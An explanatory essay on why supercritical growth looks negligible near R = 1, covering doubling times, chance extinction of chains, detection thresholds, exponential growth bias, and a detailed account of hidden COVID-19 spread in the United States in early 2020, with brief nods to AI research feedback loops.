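# Why growth just past a critical threshold looks negligible, from epidemics to AI feedback loops

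## What a reproduction number is, and why growth above one starts small

In some processes, each event can cause more events of the same kind. An infected person infects others, who infect others in turn. A neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases more neutrons. An AI system does part of the research that leads to a better AI system. Whether such a process grows or dies away depends on its reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new units (infections, neutrons, improvements) that one unit produces. The threshold is R = 1. Below it the process is subcritical and every chain of successors eventually ends, while above it the process is supercritical and a chain can keep growing until it runs short of people to infect or nuclei to split.

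Crossing the threshold turns a process that would die out into one that grows, but at first its size hardly changes. If two outbreaks start with three cases each, one with an R of 0.9 and the other with an R of 1.1, the expected numbers five generations later are about two and five. The first outbreak is dying out and the second will keep growing unless something lowers R, but a health office that saw only the counts could not tell them apart. Visible figures therefore stay low both before the threshold and for a while after it, when growth is already under way. Epidemiologists have worked out the arithmetic of both periods in the most detail.

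### From the reproduction number to the doubling time

R contains no information about time. Parag, Thompson and Donnelly (2022) point out in *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* that an R of 2 means each generation of infections is twice as large as the one before. But the generations may be three days or three weeks apart. To work out how fast infections grow, we also need the generation time, T, which is the average time for one trip round the feedback loop, from one infection to those it causes. Dushoff and Park (2021), in *Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention*, call R the strength of an epidemic and the growth rate its speed.

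If every infection took exactly T to produce its successors, the number of cases would multiply by R once in every period T. The growth rate r, the proportional increase per unit of time, is then ln R / T, and the doubling time is ln 2 / r, or

doubling time = T × ln 2 / ln R.

Generation times vary from case to case. Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, showed that the formula connecting R with r depends on this variation. A given R produces faster growth when generation times are spread out, because infections that come earlier than average start compounding earlier, and this more than makes up for the late ones. The formula for equal generation times therefore gives the highest R that an observed growth rate allows. In the simplest epidemic model, where infected people recover at a constant rate,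 R = 1 + rT. For the 1918 influenza in American cities, with growth of 0.20 per day (a doubling time of 3.5 days) and a generation time of 2.85 days, the upper bound is 1.77 and the simplest model gives 1.57. Using observed intervals between cases in Japanese households, Wallinga and Lipsitch estimated R at 1.73.

Close to the threshold, the choice of formula makes little difference because ln R is almost equal to R − 1, and the doubling time is roughly 0.7 × T / (R − 1). Cases double in about one generation at an R of 2, seven generations at 1.1, and seventy at 1.01. For an infection with a generation time T of five days, seventy generations take nearly a year. A supercritical process this close to the threshold grows so slowly that it looks almost the same as one that isn't growing.

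The generation time matters as much as R does. Andes virus, a hantavirus that caused a cluster of illness on a cruise ship in 2026, had an R of about 2.1 in an earlier Argentine outbreak. That is similar to COVID-19's R in early 2020, which most official sources put between 2 and 3. But a person infected with Andes virus develops symptoms about 23 days after the person who infected them, so the formula above gives a doubling time of three weeks. In *Scenario analysis for potential community spread of Andes virus (ANDV)*, Marziano, De Bellis and colleagues (2026) simulated outbreaks starting from one case with no countermeasures. After four months, about three quarters of them had fewer than 50 cases. European COVID-19 cases doubled about every three days before lockdowns, according to *Challenges in control of COVID-19* by Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021). At that rate, cases would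 double forty times in four months, which would take a single case past the world's population.

### The first quiet period: chains that end

Below the threshold, one introduced case leads on average to R further cases, those lead to R² more, and so on. The sum 1 + R + R² + … equals 1/(1 − R). Including the first case, a single introduction produces an average of 2 cases when R is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99, and then the chain stops. For a given R, total cases are therefore a fixed multiple of introduced cases. If travellers bring in ten cases a month and R stays at 0.9, the region has about a hundred cases a month, and that number does not grow.

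This amplification makes clusters larger as R approaches one, but cluster size is an unreliable warning in practice. *Modeling Control Strategies of Respiratory Pathogens* describes a thousand simulated epidemics at each of twenty levels of transmissibility. Near the threshold, the sizes of self-ending outbreaks varied so widely that their average meant little. A cluster of thirty cases may be the result of chance at an R of 0.9.

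R can also jump past the range where warning signs would appear. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* (Arinaminpathy and McLean, 2009) simulates an animal virus that adapts to humans through successive mutations. When one of the intermediate forms had an R of 0.9, large clusters that died out on their own often preceded the epidemic. When the intermediate forms stayed at 0.1 and the last mutation raised R to 2, clusters rarely exceeded four cases. In one such run, the virus entered the human population 6,173 times before an epidemic began, and only 0.16 per cent of these outbreaks went beyond two cases. An absence of large outbreaks is therefore weak evidence that the threshold is far off, unless there is reason to think that R moves in small steps.

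### The second quiet period: growth that does not show

Now suppose R stays at 2, the generation time is three days, and one person is infected at the start. The number of people currently infected doubles every three days, reaching about a thousand at day 30 and a million at day 60. Halfway through, the number is about a thousandth of what it will be at day 60. The table gives the height of the curve on a chart one metre tall, first with a linear axis that ends at the day-60 count, then with a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances represent multiplication by equal factors.

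| Day | People infected | Height on a linear axis | Height on a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.001 mm | 0 cm |
| 15 | 32 | 0.03 mm | 25 cm |
| 30 | 1,024 | 1 mm | 50 cm |
| 45 | 32,768 | 3 cm | 75 cm |
| 57 | 524,288 | 50 cm | 95 cm |
| 60 | 1,048,576 | 100 cm | 100 cm |

On the linear chart, the line looks flat for a month and then rises steeply some time after day 45. No change in the spread causes this upturn, since each case produces two more on day 54, just as on day 6. The logarithmic chart shows a straight line with the same slope throughout. Anyone with reliable counts for the first two weeks could have extended that line to predict later counts, for as long as R stayed the same.

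A constant R is the simplest case. If R instead rises slowly through one, growth is slowest at first, and the second quiet period lasts longer than it would with a constant R.

### Chains that fail by chance

The table shows an average, but a chain of infections that starts from one case can die out by chance even when R is above one. For example, the first infected person may recover before meeting anyone. In the simplest model, where everyone transmits at the same rate and infectious periods end at random, such a chain dies out with probability 1/R. That is half of all chains at an R of 2 and 91 per cent at 1.1. With n cases at the start, all n chains must die out for the outbreak to end, so the probability falls to 1/Rⁿ.

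Uneven transmission makes introductions fail more often, because most infected people then infect nobody and the epidemic depends on a few who infect many. At the R of 2.1 that Marziano and colleagues used for Andes virus, the simple formula predicts that 47 per cent of introductions fail. In their simulations, which include superspreading, more than 70 per cent fail.

A failed chain is therefore weak evidence of which side of the threshold a process is on. Even when R is 1.1, ten separate introductions will all die out with a probability of 39 per cent. Dibble, O'Dea and colleagues (2016) observe in *Waiting time to infectious disease emergence* that a disease can be above the threshold for a long time while causing only small clusters. Arinaminpathy and McLean asked how many failures would prove that H5N1 bird flu could never adapt to humans, when it had already caused more than 400 human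 cases with little or no spread between people. No number of failures could prove this, because each one lowers the plausible chance of an epidemic per introduction, but never to zero. After the first hundred cases, each further failure hardly lowers it.

Chance matters only while few people are infected. Hartfield and Alizon (2013), in *Introducing the Outbreak Threshold in Epidemiology*, calculated how many people must be infected at once before an outbreak is unlikely to die out by chance. The chance of extinction falls below 1 per cent at about 5 / ln R infected people, which is seven when R is 2 and about fifty when R is 1.1. For a smallpox outbreak that began with a laboratory release in Birmingham in 1966, they used a stricter limit of one in a thousand, allowed for uneven transmission, and got a threshold of about nine people. Britain had already eliminated smallpox, and doctors did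 not recognise the disease until around the 45th case, so the outbreak had very probably passed that threshold well before anyone knew about it.

### Detection level and lead time

What ends the second quiet period is a fact about the observer as well as about the process. The detection level is the size at which a given method of observation can tell the growing quantity from background and noise. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics*, give it a compact form:

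cases at detection ≈ d × R^g / p.

Here p is the share of infected people whom the system tests, d is the number of positive results that triggers an alarm, and g is the delay between infection and result, counted in generations. Suppose one infected person in twenty is hospitalized and tested (p = 0.05), three positive results trigger the alarm (d = 3), and the delay is three generations (g = 3). On average, it takes sixty infections to produce three such patients. With an R of 2, the epidemic grows eightfold while those patients fall ill and their tests are processed, so the alarm sounds at 480 cases.

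Lead time is the time between noticing the growth and when it does serious harm or can no longer be controlled. Under steady growth, it equals the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings that remain. If serious harm begins at a million cases and cases double every three days, detecting the growth at a thousand cases leaves about thirty days. A tenfold improvement in detection, to a hundred cases, adds about ten days.

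Detecting an outbreak at a lower case count gains little time when growth is fast. By the estimates that Liu and colleagues used, the world noticed COVID-19 in Wuhan at about 3,400 cases. In their model, routine testing of hospital patients for new viruses would have found it at about 2,300, a third fewer, but only three days earlier. For HIV/AIDS, which spreads far more slowly, hospital testing gains 110 weeks in the same model.

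Delay also shortens the time left to respond after the alarm is raised. Pellis and colleagues found that in most places at least nine days passed on average between a COVID-19 infection and admission to hospital. A measure that cut transmission at once would therefore not show in the figures for nine days, during which daily cases could rise eightfold. They argue that growth rates and delays are a better guide to when to act than a precise value of R. This seems right for timing, because the same R of 2.2 fits both an epidemic that doubles in seven days and one that doubles in less than four, depending on the generation time.

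### Small, hidden or misjudged

Early growth can go unnoticed because the quantity is small, because a background hides it, or because observers misjudge figures they already have. A remedy for one of these problems doesn't help with the others.

A small outbreak is easy to miss because tests may not reach anyone who is infected, which leaves no data to interpret. *Feasibility of wastewater-based detection of emergent pandemics through a global network* estimates the chance that testing sewage from every inbound flight at 20 major airports would have detected the new coronavirus. The chance was 0.9 per cent by 30 December 2019, 6.4 per cent by 7 January and more than 25 per cent by 14 January. It rose roughly in step with the epidemic, so it was lowest when detection would have been most useful. More tests or more sensitive ones would make early detection more likely.

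Background illness can hide a new disease even when every case is recorded. If a region typically has 1,000 people with a cough and fever from familiar causes, chance alone moves that number up or down by about 30. In the example with three-day doubling, the new disease adds 32 patients by day 15, about the size of an ordinary fluctuation, and takes until about day 20 to reach the hundred or so that would stand out clearly. A test that recognises the new disease would separate its cases from the background on the first day. Dilution can also delay detection. Liu and colleagues modelled sewage monitoring with an alarm that depends on the share of the population infected, so a larger catchment needs more cases to trigger it. In Wuhan, with 650,000 people per treatment plant, monitoring would have detected COVID-19 at about 4,600 cases, later than doctors did. It would have detected the disease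 before doctors only in catchments of fewer than 480,000 people.

People misjudge exponential growth even when the figures are complete and correct. In an experiment in *Intuition and exponential growth*, participants projected the final size of an outbreak that would in fact reach close to a million cases. The median answer was 15,000 among people who had read that cases grew by 26 per cent a day, and 256,000 among people who had read the equivalent, that cases doubled every three days. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked Americans in March 2020 for the case counts of the previous five days. The average answers formed nearly a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so people were wrong more about the shape of the growth than about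 how bad things were.

Knowing about the bias does not prevent it. Most participants in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* expected other people to underestimate the growth, and then underestimated it themselves. Changing the chart helps more. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of an invented epidemic and asked them to predict the count on day 30. Underestimates were worst on a linear axis stretched to fit a larger outbreak, which is the usual way of plotting a country that is a few weeks behind its neighbour. Logarithmic axes brought the answers closer to the truth, and stretching those axes made no difference.

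Logarithmic charts can make growth easier to predict but daily figures harder to read. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) found that 96 per cent of students with a logarithmic chart correctly picked the path that a growing outbreak would follow, compared with 60 per cent with a linear one. But only 42 per cent could read off a single day's cases from the logarithmic chart, compared with 86 per cent from the linear one.

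## COVID-19 in the United States, January and February 2020

On 15 January 2020 a man returned to Washington State from Wuhan, the Chinese city where COVID-19 first appeared. Four days later he went to a clinic in Snohomish County, near Seattle, feeling ill, and he became the first confirmed case in the United States. The official count barely rose over the next five weeks. Schuchat (2020), in *Public Health Response to the Initiation and Spread of Pandemic COVID-19*, a review for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), reports 14 cases in six states between 21 January and 23 February. Twelve of these people had arrived from China, and the other two lived with someone already diagnosed. There were another 39 cases among people repatriated from affected areas abroad.

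On 26 February a test confirmed COVID-19 in a Californian who had not travelled and had been ill since 13 February. Santa Clara County, California, found a similar case the next day, and Snohomish County, Washington, found one on 28 February. The national case count then rose more than a thousandfold in three weeks. By 25 March Washington State alone had reported 2,580 cases and 132 deaths.

Judging by these counts, an epidemic began at the end of February. Viral genomes and stored swabs put its start about a month earlier.

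### Dating an arrival that nobody saw

When a virus multiplies, its genome picks up copying errors, and later copies inherit some of them. The genome of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, has nearly 30,000 letters, and about two of them change per month along a chain of infections. We can therefore roughly estimate when two patients' chains separated by counting the letters that differ between their viruses. If many patients in one area carry viruses with the same rare mutations, those viruses probably descend from a single arrival, which can't be later than their most recent common ancestor.

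In *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in Washington state*, Bedford, Greninger and colleagues (2020) compared 455 viral genomes collected from Washington patients up to 15 March. Of these, 384 belonged to one closely related group descended from viruses in China. The median estimate for the date of that group's common ancestor was 2 February, with a 95 per cent range from 22 January to 10 February. Another 39 genomes came from a later introduction from Europe.

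Virus genomes also show how fast an outbreak grew. Two chains of infection traced back in time are likely to meet in the same person only when few people were infected. In a fast-growing outbreak, few people are infected only near the start, so most branches of the virus's family tree join close to its root. Bedford and colleagues used the pattern of joins to estimate a doubling time of 3.4 days, with a range of 2.6 to 4.6. At that rate, one infection on 2 February becomes about 200 by 28 February, the day Snohomish County found its first case in someone who had not travelled.

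Stored swabs provide an independent check. The Seattle Flu Study had been collecting samples from people with respiratory illness since November 2018, and in 2020 it tested the recent ones for the new virus. According to *Evidence for Limited Early Spread of COVID-19 Within the United States* (Jorden, Rudman and colleagues, 2020), another CDC review, all 5,270 samples from 1 January to 20 February were negative. In the week beginning 21 February, 8 of 1,255 samples were positive, and the following week 29 of 1,862 were.

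The negative samples do not prove that the virus was absent before 21 February, since they are statistically compatible with up to about one infected sample in 1,800 over those seven weeks. Two deaths in Santa Clara County, California, are direct evidence of earlier spread. A woman fell ill on 31 January and died on 6 February, and an unrelated man died at home between 13 and 17 February. Neither had been abroad in the weeks before, and the CDC later found the virus in tissue from both. An unidentified person also carried the Washington lineage on to a cruise ship that left San Francisco on 11 February.

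### Did the first patient start the outbreak?

The first patient's virus, WA1, looked like a direct ancestor of the Washington lineage, which has all of WA1's mutations and two more. On 29 February, researchers sequenced the virus from the new Snohomish County case and suggested that WA1 might have been spreading undetected for six weeks.

In the April preprint of *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in Washington State*, Bedford, Greninger and colleagues (2020) estimated that an unrelated second arrival would have had a roughly 3 per cent chance of looking like WA1's descendant. They based this on the 6 of 224 genomes from mainland China that had WA1's distinctive combination of mutations. They called the calculation extremely rough, because the Chinese genomes were not a random sample and travellers to Washington may have come from places where the variant was common. Their simulations gave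 a median of 400 infections by 1 March if the outbreak began with WA1 on 15 January.

To test whether WA1 was the founder, Worobey, Pekar and colleagues (2020), in *The emergence of SARS-CoV-2 in Europe and North America*, simulated 1,000 epidemics starting from WA1 on 15 January and drew 294 genomes from each. An infected person passes the virus on within four to eight days, whereas a new mutation appears about every fifteen, so close relatives of WA1 should still have been circulating in March. Viruses one mutation away from WA1 appeared in 95.5 per cent of the simulated samples, but the real sample had none. No simulated epidemic reproduced the real family tree, in which two mutations separate WA1 from everything else. Simulating slower growth or faster mutation did not change this result.

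Some genomes from British Columbia seemed to fill the gap, but Worobey and colleagues argue that sequencing errors explain them. A larger Washington sample later contained one lineage without the two mutations, but 99 per cent of simulations starting from WA1 produced more than one. Somebody else more likely brought in the founding virus around 1 February, perhaps one of about 40,000 US residents who returned from China under loose screening. This evidence is stronger than the 3 per cent figure, which depends on how well a few hundred genomes represent China, but it is not conclusive. Jorden and colleagues note that investigators found no infections among the first patient's contacts, but they do not rule out that he infected someone who never had symptoms, or that another passenger on his flight started the outbreak.

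If Worobey and colleagues are right, the first known introduction died out. Contact tracing was probably the main reason, though some chains of transmission die out by chance even when R is well above one. Testing and isolation also ended an outbreak in Germany, where a visitor from Shanghai had started a chain that infected 16 employees of a car-parts company. The virus that spread through northern Italy soon afterwards probably came from China separately. Two small clusters in California also seem to have ended without starting a larger epidemic.

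These successes gave officials more time, but they also made the situation look safer than it was. Officials had followed up the known cases and found no further spread, while an untested traveller who arrived later started a separate chain of transmission. An introduction spreading among untested people adds no cases to the official count, so in the count it looks the same as one that has ended.

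Worobey and colleagues credit the disputed inference of 29 February with a decisive role in Washington's early adoption of social distancing. The inference probably overstated how long the virus had been spreading undetected, which was closer to four weeks than six, but the decision depended on whether there was hidden spread, and there was.

### Reported cases and actual infections

In *Estimating unobserved SARS-CoV-2 infections in the United States*, Perkins, Cavany and colleagues (2020) estimated how many infections the country had missed, starting from known imported cases. Their model adds undetected imported infections, simulates onward transmission with an average R of 2.7, and calculates the resulting illnesses and deaths. They then kept the versions of the model that best matched the 39 deaths from local transmission reported by 12 March. Deaths are a useful benchmark because officials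 are less likely to overlook a death than a mild illness, but the 39 did not include the two February deaths in Santa Clara County.

The median estimate was 108,689 local infections by 12 March, when the country had reported 1,514 local cases. The 95 per cent range is wide, from 1,023 to 14 million, mainly because small differences in R compound over ten weeks. The conclusion that infections far outnumbered reported cases is more certain than the median. Infections exceeded 10,000 in 82.5 per cent of simulations and 100,000 in about half.

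In the model, detection also got worse during February, because testing stayed roughly constant while infections multiplied. Surveillance picked up less than 10 per cent of new symptomatic local infections for much of the month, with a low of about 1.5 per cent on 24 February. As testing expanded in March, the share recovered to about 18 per cent by 12 March. Perkins and colleagues also estimated that infections already under way on that date would cause another 827 deaths, 21 times the number reported by then.

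Davis, Chinazzi and colleagues (2021), in *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 and the first COVID-19 wave*, used a different kind of model, which tracks the virus's spread around the world through air travel and commuting. They first fitted it to cases exported from China up to 21 January. The table compares their estimates with the share implied by Perkins and colleagues' median and with a later estimate from *Substantial underestimation of SARS-CoV-2 infection in the United States*, which corrects case counts for incomplete testing and test errors.

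| Date in 2020 | Share of US infections in the official count | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March | 0.9% | 0.1–3.5% | Davis and colleagues |
| 12 March | 1.4% | 0.01–100% | Perkins and colleagues |
| 14 March | 1.7% | 0.2–5.5% | Davis and colleagues |
| 18 April | 11% | 5–32% | *Substantial underestimation of SARS-CoV-2 infection in the United States* |

The estimates for March agree well, but both models assume that infections grew exponentially from early imports, so they could share an error. The models' dates for individual places are less certain. Davis and colleagues define the start of local transmission as the day when a state first produces ten new infections, because a chain of transmission is then very unlikely to die out by chance. Their central estimates are the week of 19 January for California and the week of 2 February for New York. Worobey and colleagues use genomes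 to date the introduction behind New York City's largest cluster to about 12 February. Both estimates for New York have ranges of several weeks, so they are compatible, but the model from Davis and colleagues may date the state's epidemic somewhat too early.

Reported cases rose about a thousandfold in three weeks, doubling roughly every two days. At the 3.4-day doubling time estimated for Washington, infections would have grown only about seventyfold in that time. Much of the remaining increase came from wider testing, which detected infections that were already there.

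Low counts were just as misleading at the county level. In *Estimating the undetected emergence of COVID-19 in the US*, Javan, Fox and Meyers (2023) calculated that a county with a single reported case by 16 March had, on average, a 71 per cent chance of already having an undetected epidemic.

### Why surveillance found nothing

The simplest reason for the low count was that hardly anyone qualified for a test. Until 27 February, CDC guidance gave priority to people who had travelled to an affected area or had contact with a known case. *Epidemiologic Findings from Case Investigations and Contact Tracing for First 200 Cases*, a study of Santa Clara County, describes how the criteria widened from people with lower respiratory illness who had been to Wuhan to those who had been anywhere in China, then to patients hospitalised with unexplained severe respiratory disease, and finally to anyone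 with matching symptoms.

Under the early testing rules, a traveller with no symptoms could infect a neighbour, who could infect a colleague, and neither the neighbour nor the colleague would qualify for a test. The share of infected people tested, p in Liu and colleagues' detection formula, was therefore close to zero for infections acquired inside the country. No alarm based on test results could have gone off early, however few positives it required. Officials were in effect using counts of imported cases to judge whether the virus was spreading within the country.

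The travel rules also lagged behind the spread of the virus. Air journeys from China fell by 86 per cent between January and February, to about 70,000. But in February 1.74 million travellers arrived from Europe's Schengen area, where the virus was spreading quickly, including 139,305 from Italy. Airport screening found few cases. Schuchat reports that by 21 April staff had screened about 268,000 returning travellers, and testing had confirmed 14 cases among them.

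A second kind of surveillance, called syndromic surveillance, looks for unusual numbers of patients with particular symptoms, so it does not depend on tests for the virus. About 4,000 US health facilities send emergency-department records to a national system for this purpose. Jorden and colleagues examined 14 counties that had early outbreaks, including those around Seattle and New York. They found no substantial increase before 28 February in the share of visits for fever with cough or breathing difficulty, and concluded that the disease was still too rare to show up.

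In Seattle, the coronavirus was rare compared with other illness. On 1 March, 4.5 per cent of people had an influenza-like illness. Bedford and colleagues estimated that 1.1 per cent of samples from people with acute respiratory illness contained the coronavirus. Multiplying the two gives about 0.05 per cent of the population, or one coronavirus infection for every ninety people with influenza-like illness. This is a rough estimate because it leaves out people without symptoms. By this estimate, emergency departments would have had to notice an increase of about one per cent in patients with fever and cough in the middle of the influenza season.

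Syndromic surveillance did detect the epidemic once it was large enough. Silverman, Hupert and Washburne (2020), in *Using influenza surveillance networks to estimate state-specific prevalence of SARS-CoV-2*, found a clear surge in influenza-like illness in March that influenza did not explain. If a third of infected people sought care, the surge corresponded to 8.7 million new infections in the three weeks from 8 March. *Substantial underestimation of SARS-CoV-2 infection in the United States* estimated fewer infections, 6.5 million, for the whole period up to 18 April. The 8.7 million figure depends heavily on the assumed share, and falls to 5.8 million if half of infected people sought care.

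Antibody surveys would not have helped much in February either. Jorden and colleagues consider a survey of the Seattle area, which has 3.5 million people, after the first 3,500 infections. One person in a thousand would have antibodies. A test with a 1% false positive rate would produce ten false positives for every true one.

Testing for the virus itself, among people outside the official criteria, worked with much smaller numbers. From 5 to 14 March, four urgent care clinics in Santa Clara County looked for the virus in residents with respiratory symptoms who had neither travelled to an affected area nor met a known case. *Rapid Sentinel Surveillance for COVID-19* (Zwald, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports that 53 of 226 such patients, or 23 per cent, had influenza. The county laboratory could test only five to ten of the remaining samples a day. It tested 79 and found the coronavirus in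 nine, or 11 per cent. If the untested patients were similar, about 8 per cent of all the patients had COVID-19.

Those 79 tests confirmed that the virus was spreading in the county. On 16 March, based on these results and a growing number of unexplained cases, Santa Clara and five neighbouring counties ordered residents to stay at home. Two weeks earlier, the same number of tests could more easily have missed the virus. If 1.1 per cent of samples were positive, as in Seattle on 1 March, 79 tests would have had about a 58 per cent chance of finding at least one case. In mid-February they would almost certainly have found none. Earlier detection would have required thousands of tests, and the Seattle Flu Study had roughly that many samples in its freezers. Worobey and colleagues point to long delays before the Food and Drug Administration, the US regulator, approved testing of those samples.

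### Why people dismissed the figures

According to Schuchat, federal and local authorities did not recommend limits on gatherings in February because the number of cases was low and the outbreak seemed contained. In the last week of the month, more than a million people attended Mardi Gras in Louisiana, about 175 attended an international conference in Boston, and more than 100 attended a funeral in Albany, Georgia. Cases rose in all three places over the following weeks. Dougherty County, the small rural county that includes Albany, later had one of the highest rates of COVID-19 in the country.

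A common explanation for this kind of complacency is the tendency to underestimate exponential growth, which psychologists call exponential growth bias. Wagenaar and Sagaria demonstrated it in 1975 by having people continue exponentially growing series by intuition. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, summarize the result as a formula. If a series really grows as e^(bx), where x counts the steps and b sets the rate, people continue it approximately as

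α × e^(βbx),

with α equal to one or slightly more and β typically below 0.2. People do expect the series to keep multiplying, but by far too small a factor. Suppose cases double at every step. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, people expect growth of about 15 per cent per step. After five steps the true number has grown 32-fold, and they expect it to have doubled.

Lammers and colleagues asked Americans to recall five days of case counts, and the participants underestimated the growth over those days by 45.7 per cent. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did. In one of two further experiments on correcting the error, some participants first read three sentences explaining that cases do not rise at a steady pace and had been doubling every three days. Their estimates were closer to the real curve than a control group's, but part of the bias remained.

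In the third experiment, participants learned the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, then estimated the number of cases 15 days later. Half gave only that estimate, while the others first made four intermediate estimates, three days apart. The一second group's final estimates were 173 per cent higher than the first group's. In both experiments, the people who received help were also more supportive of social distancing. This is good evidence that the bias affected opinion, because the help was randomly assigned. But Lammers and colleagues measured support immediately afterwards, in an online survey, and the experiments do not show whether anyone changed their behaviour.

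Lammers and colleagues suggest that the same bias explains why President Trump kept returning to the low number of early American infections. Their experiments can't show that, and the explanation fits February poorly. Exponential growth bias is an error in extending a growing series, and the official count was hardly growing. With 14 cases in five weeks, even someone with perfect intuition for exponentials would have had little to extrapolate. To see the danger, they would have had to apply the growth rate from Wuhan, or later from northern Italy, to an unmeasured number of American infections. By mid-March the official count was doubling every few days, and the bias could do more harm.

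People also had a reasonable argument for worrying less, since influenza was killing far more Americans than COVID-19 in February 2020. The first deaths from local transmission that officials reported at the time date from 29 February. The comparison with influenza was accurate about current harm, involved no misjudgment of exponential growth, and was useful for deciding what hospitals needed that week.

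Comparing the coronavirus with seasonal influenza was a poor guide to the following month, because influenza was not doubling every few days. On 1 March, Seattle had about ninety people with influenza-like illness for every person with the coronavirus. If influenza-like illness had stayed constant and coronavirus infections had kept doubling every 3.4 days, this seemingly wide gap would have closed in 22 days.

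### What a week's delay cost

Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman of Columbia University estimated what would have happened if control measures in the United States had begun sooner. They built a model of 3,142 US counties linked by commuting and other travel, and used reported cases and deaths to infer how transmission changed as the measures took hold from 15 March. Then they reran the simulation with the same changes starting one or two weeks earlier.

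According to the final figures in Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *COVID-19 Projections*, starting control measures on 8 March would have prevented 601,667 confirmed cases and 32,335 deaths by 3 May, or 53 and 49 per cent of the national totals. In the New York metropolitan area, it would have prevented 78 per cent of deaths. If the country had started two weeks earlier than it actually did, it would have prevented about 59,000 deaths, or 91 per cent of the national total.

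New York's figure is close to what we would expect from the growth rate alone. An epidemic that doubles every 3.4 days grows about fourfold in a week, so starting measures a week earlier means starting them when the epidemic is about a quarter of the size. If everything afterwards goes the same way, the earlier start prevents about three quarters of the deaths.

The weakest assumption is that only the timing would have differed. The model assumes that people would have complied with restrictions on 8 March as they did a week later, when they had seen many more cases and deaths. It also leaves out the time governments need to decide and the economic objections they would have faced. By Davis and colleagues' estimate, surveillance had detected fewer than one in a hundred infections by 8 March, so officials would have had to justify closing schools and workplaces largely on the basis of undetected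 infections. *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, a Johns Hopkins review of the preprint, adds that the model treats all control measures as a single package, so it can't show which of them mattered, and that its results apply mainly to densely populated areas.

A separate analysis of England suggests an effect of similar size. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* estimates that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced first-wave deaths up to 1 July 2020 from 48,600 to 25,600, and one a week later would have increased them to 132,800. An earlier lockdown leaves more people without immunity, so the second wave could then have been larger unless the autumn restrictions had also come sooner, according to the same paper.

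## Diseases that return slowly: the delay between the threshold and the outbreak

A country goes through both quiet periods when a disease returns slowly, but the United States went through only the second with the coronavirus, which arrived with an R well above one. Vaccination may keep measles or mumps below the threshold for decades. Then fewer parents vaccinate their children, immunity fades with age, or the pathogen evolves, and R rises slowly over months or years until it passes one.

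Mathematicians call the lag between crossing the threshold and the first large outbreak a bifurcation delay. A bifurcation is a point where a system's stable state changes, in this case from disease-free to one where the disease is present. How long the delay lasts depends partly on what happened before the crossing.

### Regaining lost ground

In the simplest model, where infected people recover at a rate γ per day, the number of people currently infected, I, changes at the rate

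dI/dt = γ(R − 1)I.

Suppose R rises in a straight line and reaches one on day 0, so that R = 1 + bt, where t is the day and b is the daily rise. Substituting this gives dI/dt = γbtI, which has the solution

I(t) = I(0) × exp(γbt²/2).

Time appears in the formula only as a square, so the curve is symmetric about day 0, when the disease crosses the threshold. Without imported cases, infections therefore take as long to return to their starting level after the crossing as they spent falling before it.

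For example, let γ be 0.2 per day, so that an infection lasts five days on average, and let R rise by 0.002 per day. If 100 people are infected on day −100, when R is 0.8, about 14 are infected on day 0. The number returns to 100 on day 100, when R is already 1.2, so a health office that compared day −100 with day 100 would find no increase.

*A geometric analysis of the SIR, SIRS and SIRWS epidemiological models* (2020) gives a more general rule, the entry-exit function, which also applies when R does not rise in a straight line. The outbreak comes once growth after the crossing has offset the decline before it. If R rises twice as fast after the crossing as before it, for instance, the delay is 71 per cent of the time R spent below the threshold. *A geometric analysis of the SIRS compartmental model with fast information* (2023) attributes the long dormant stages between waves of an epidemic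 to the same mechanism. The arithmetic holds for any self-feeding process with a slowly rising R, which could include AI research that companies automate one task at a time.

Sometimes low infection levels themselves push R up. Satapathi, Dhar and colleagues (2022), in *Epidemic Propagation under Evolutionary Behavioral Dynamics*, modelled people who compare the burden of protection with the risk of infection. When few people are infected, protection hardly seems worth the trouble, so more and more people give it up. In simulations where this happens slowly, transmission passes the threshold while infections stay near zero, and infections jump to a high level only later.

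The symmetric curve is unrealistic once it falls below one infected person. If the example had started with its 100 infected people on day −200, when R was 0.6, the equation would give 0.03 infected people on day 0. A real disease would have died out long before then and could return only from outside.

### Adding imported cases

Now let m infected people arrive each day, so that

dI/dt = γ(R − 1)I + m.

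The table uses the same values as before, with one arrival a day, and assumes that R had been rising at this pace for a long time.

| Day | R | People currently infected | Growth per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 0.8 | 21 | 0.7% |
| −50 | 0.9 | 33 | 1.1% |
| 0 | 1.0 | 63 | 1.6% |
| 50 | 1.1 | 174 | 2.6% |
| 100 | 1.2 | 905 | 4.1% |
| 148 | 1.3 | 10,000 | 5.9% |

Infections show no abrupt change on day 0, when R passes one. They were already rising because each imported case led to a longer chain of infections as R approached one, and afterward they rise only a little faster. With the slow rise in R, infections take 148 days to reach 10,000, compared with about 81 days if R had jumped to 1.3 on day 0 and stayed there.

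The table shows averages, and real counts would vary around them. In the random version of this model, the number infected on day 0 has a standard deviation of about 28, nearly as large as the average increase from 33 to 63 over the previous fifty days. Even an office with perfect records would therefore struggle to see the trend.

A common-sense way of estimating R, from the share of new cases that are imported, would also mislead. When R is below one and cases have settled at a steady level, total cases are 1/(1 − R) times imported ones, so R equals one minus the imported share. This method gives an R of 0.93 on day 0 and 0.97 on day 50, when R is really 1.1. It can never return a value above one because it assumes that cases are steady.

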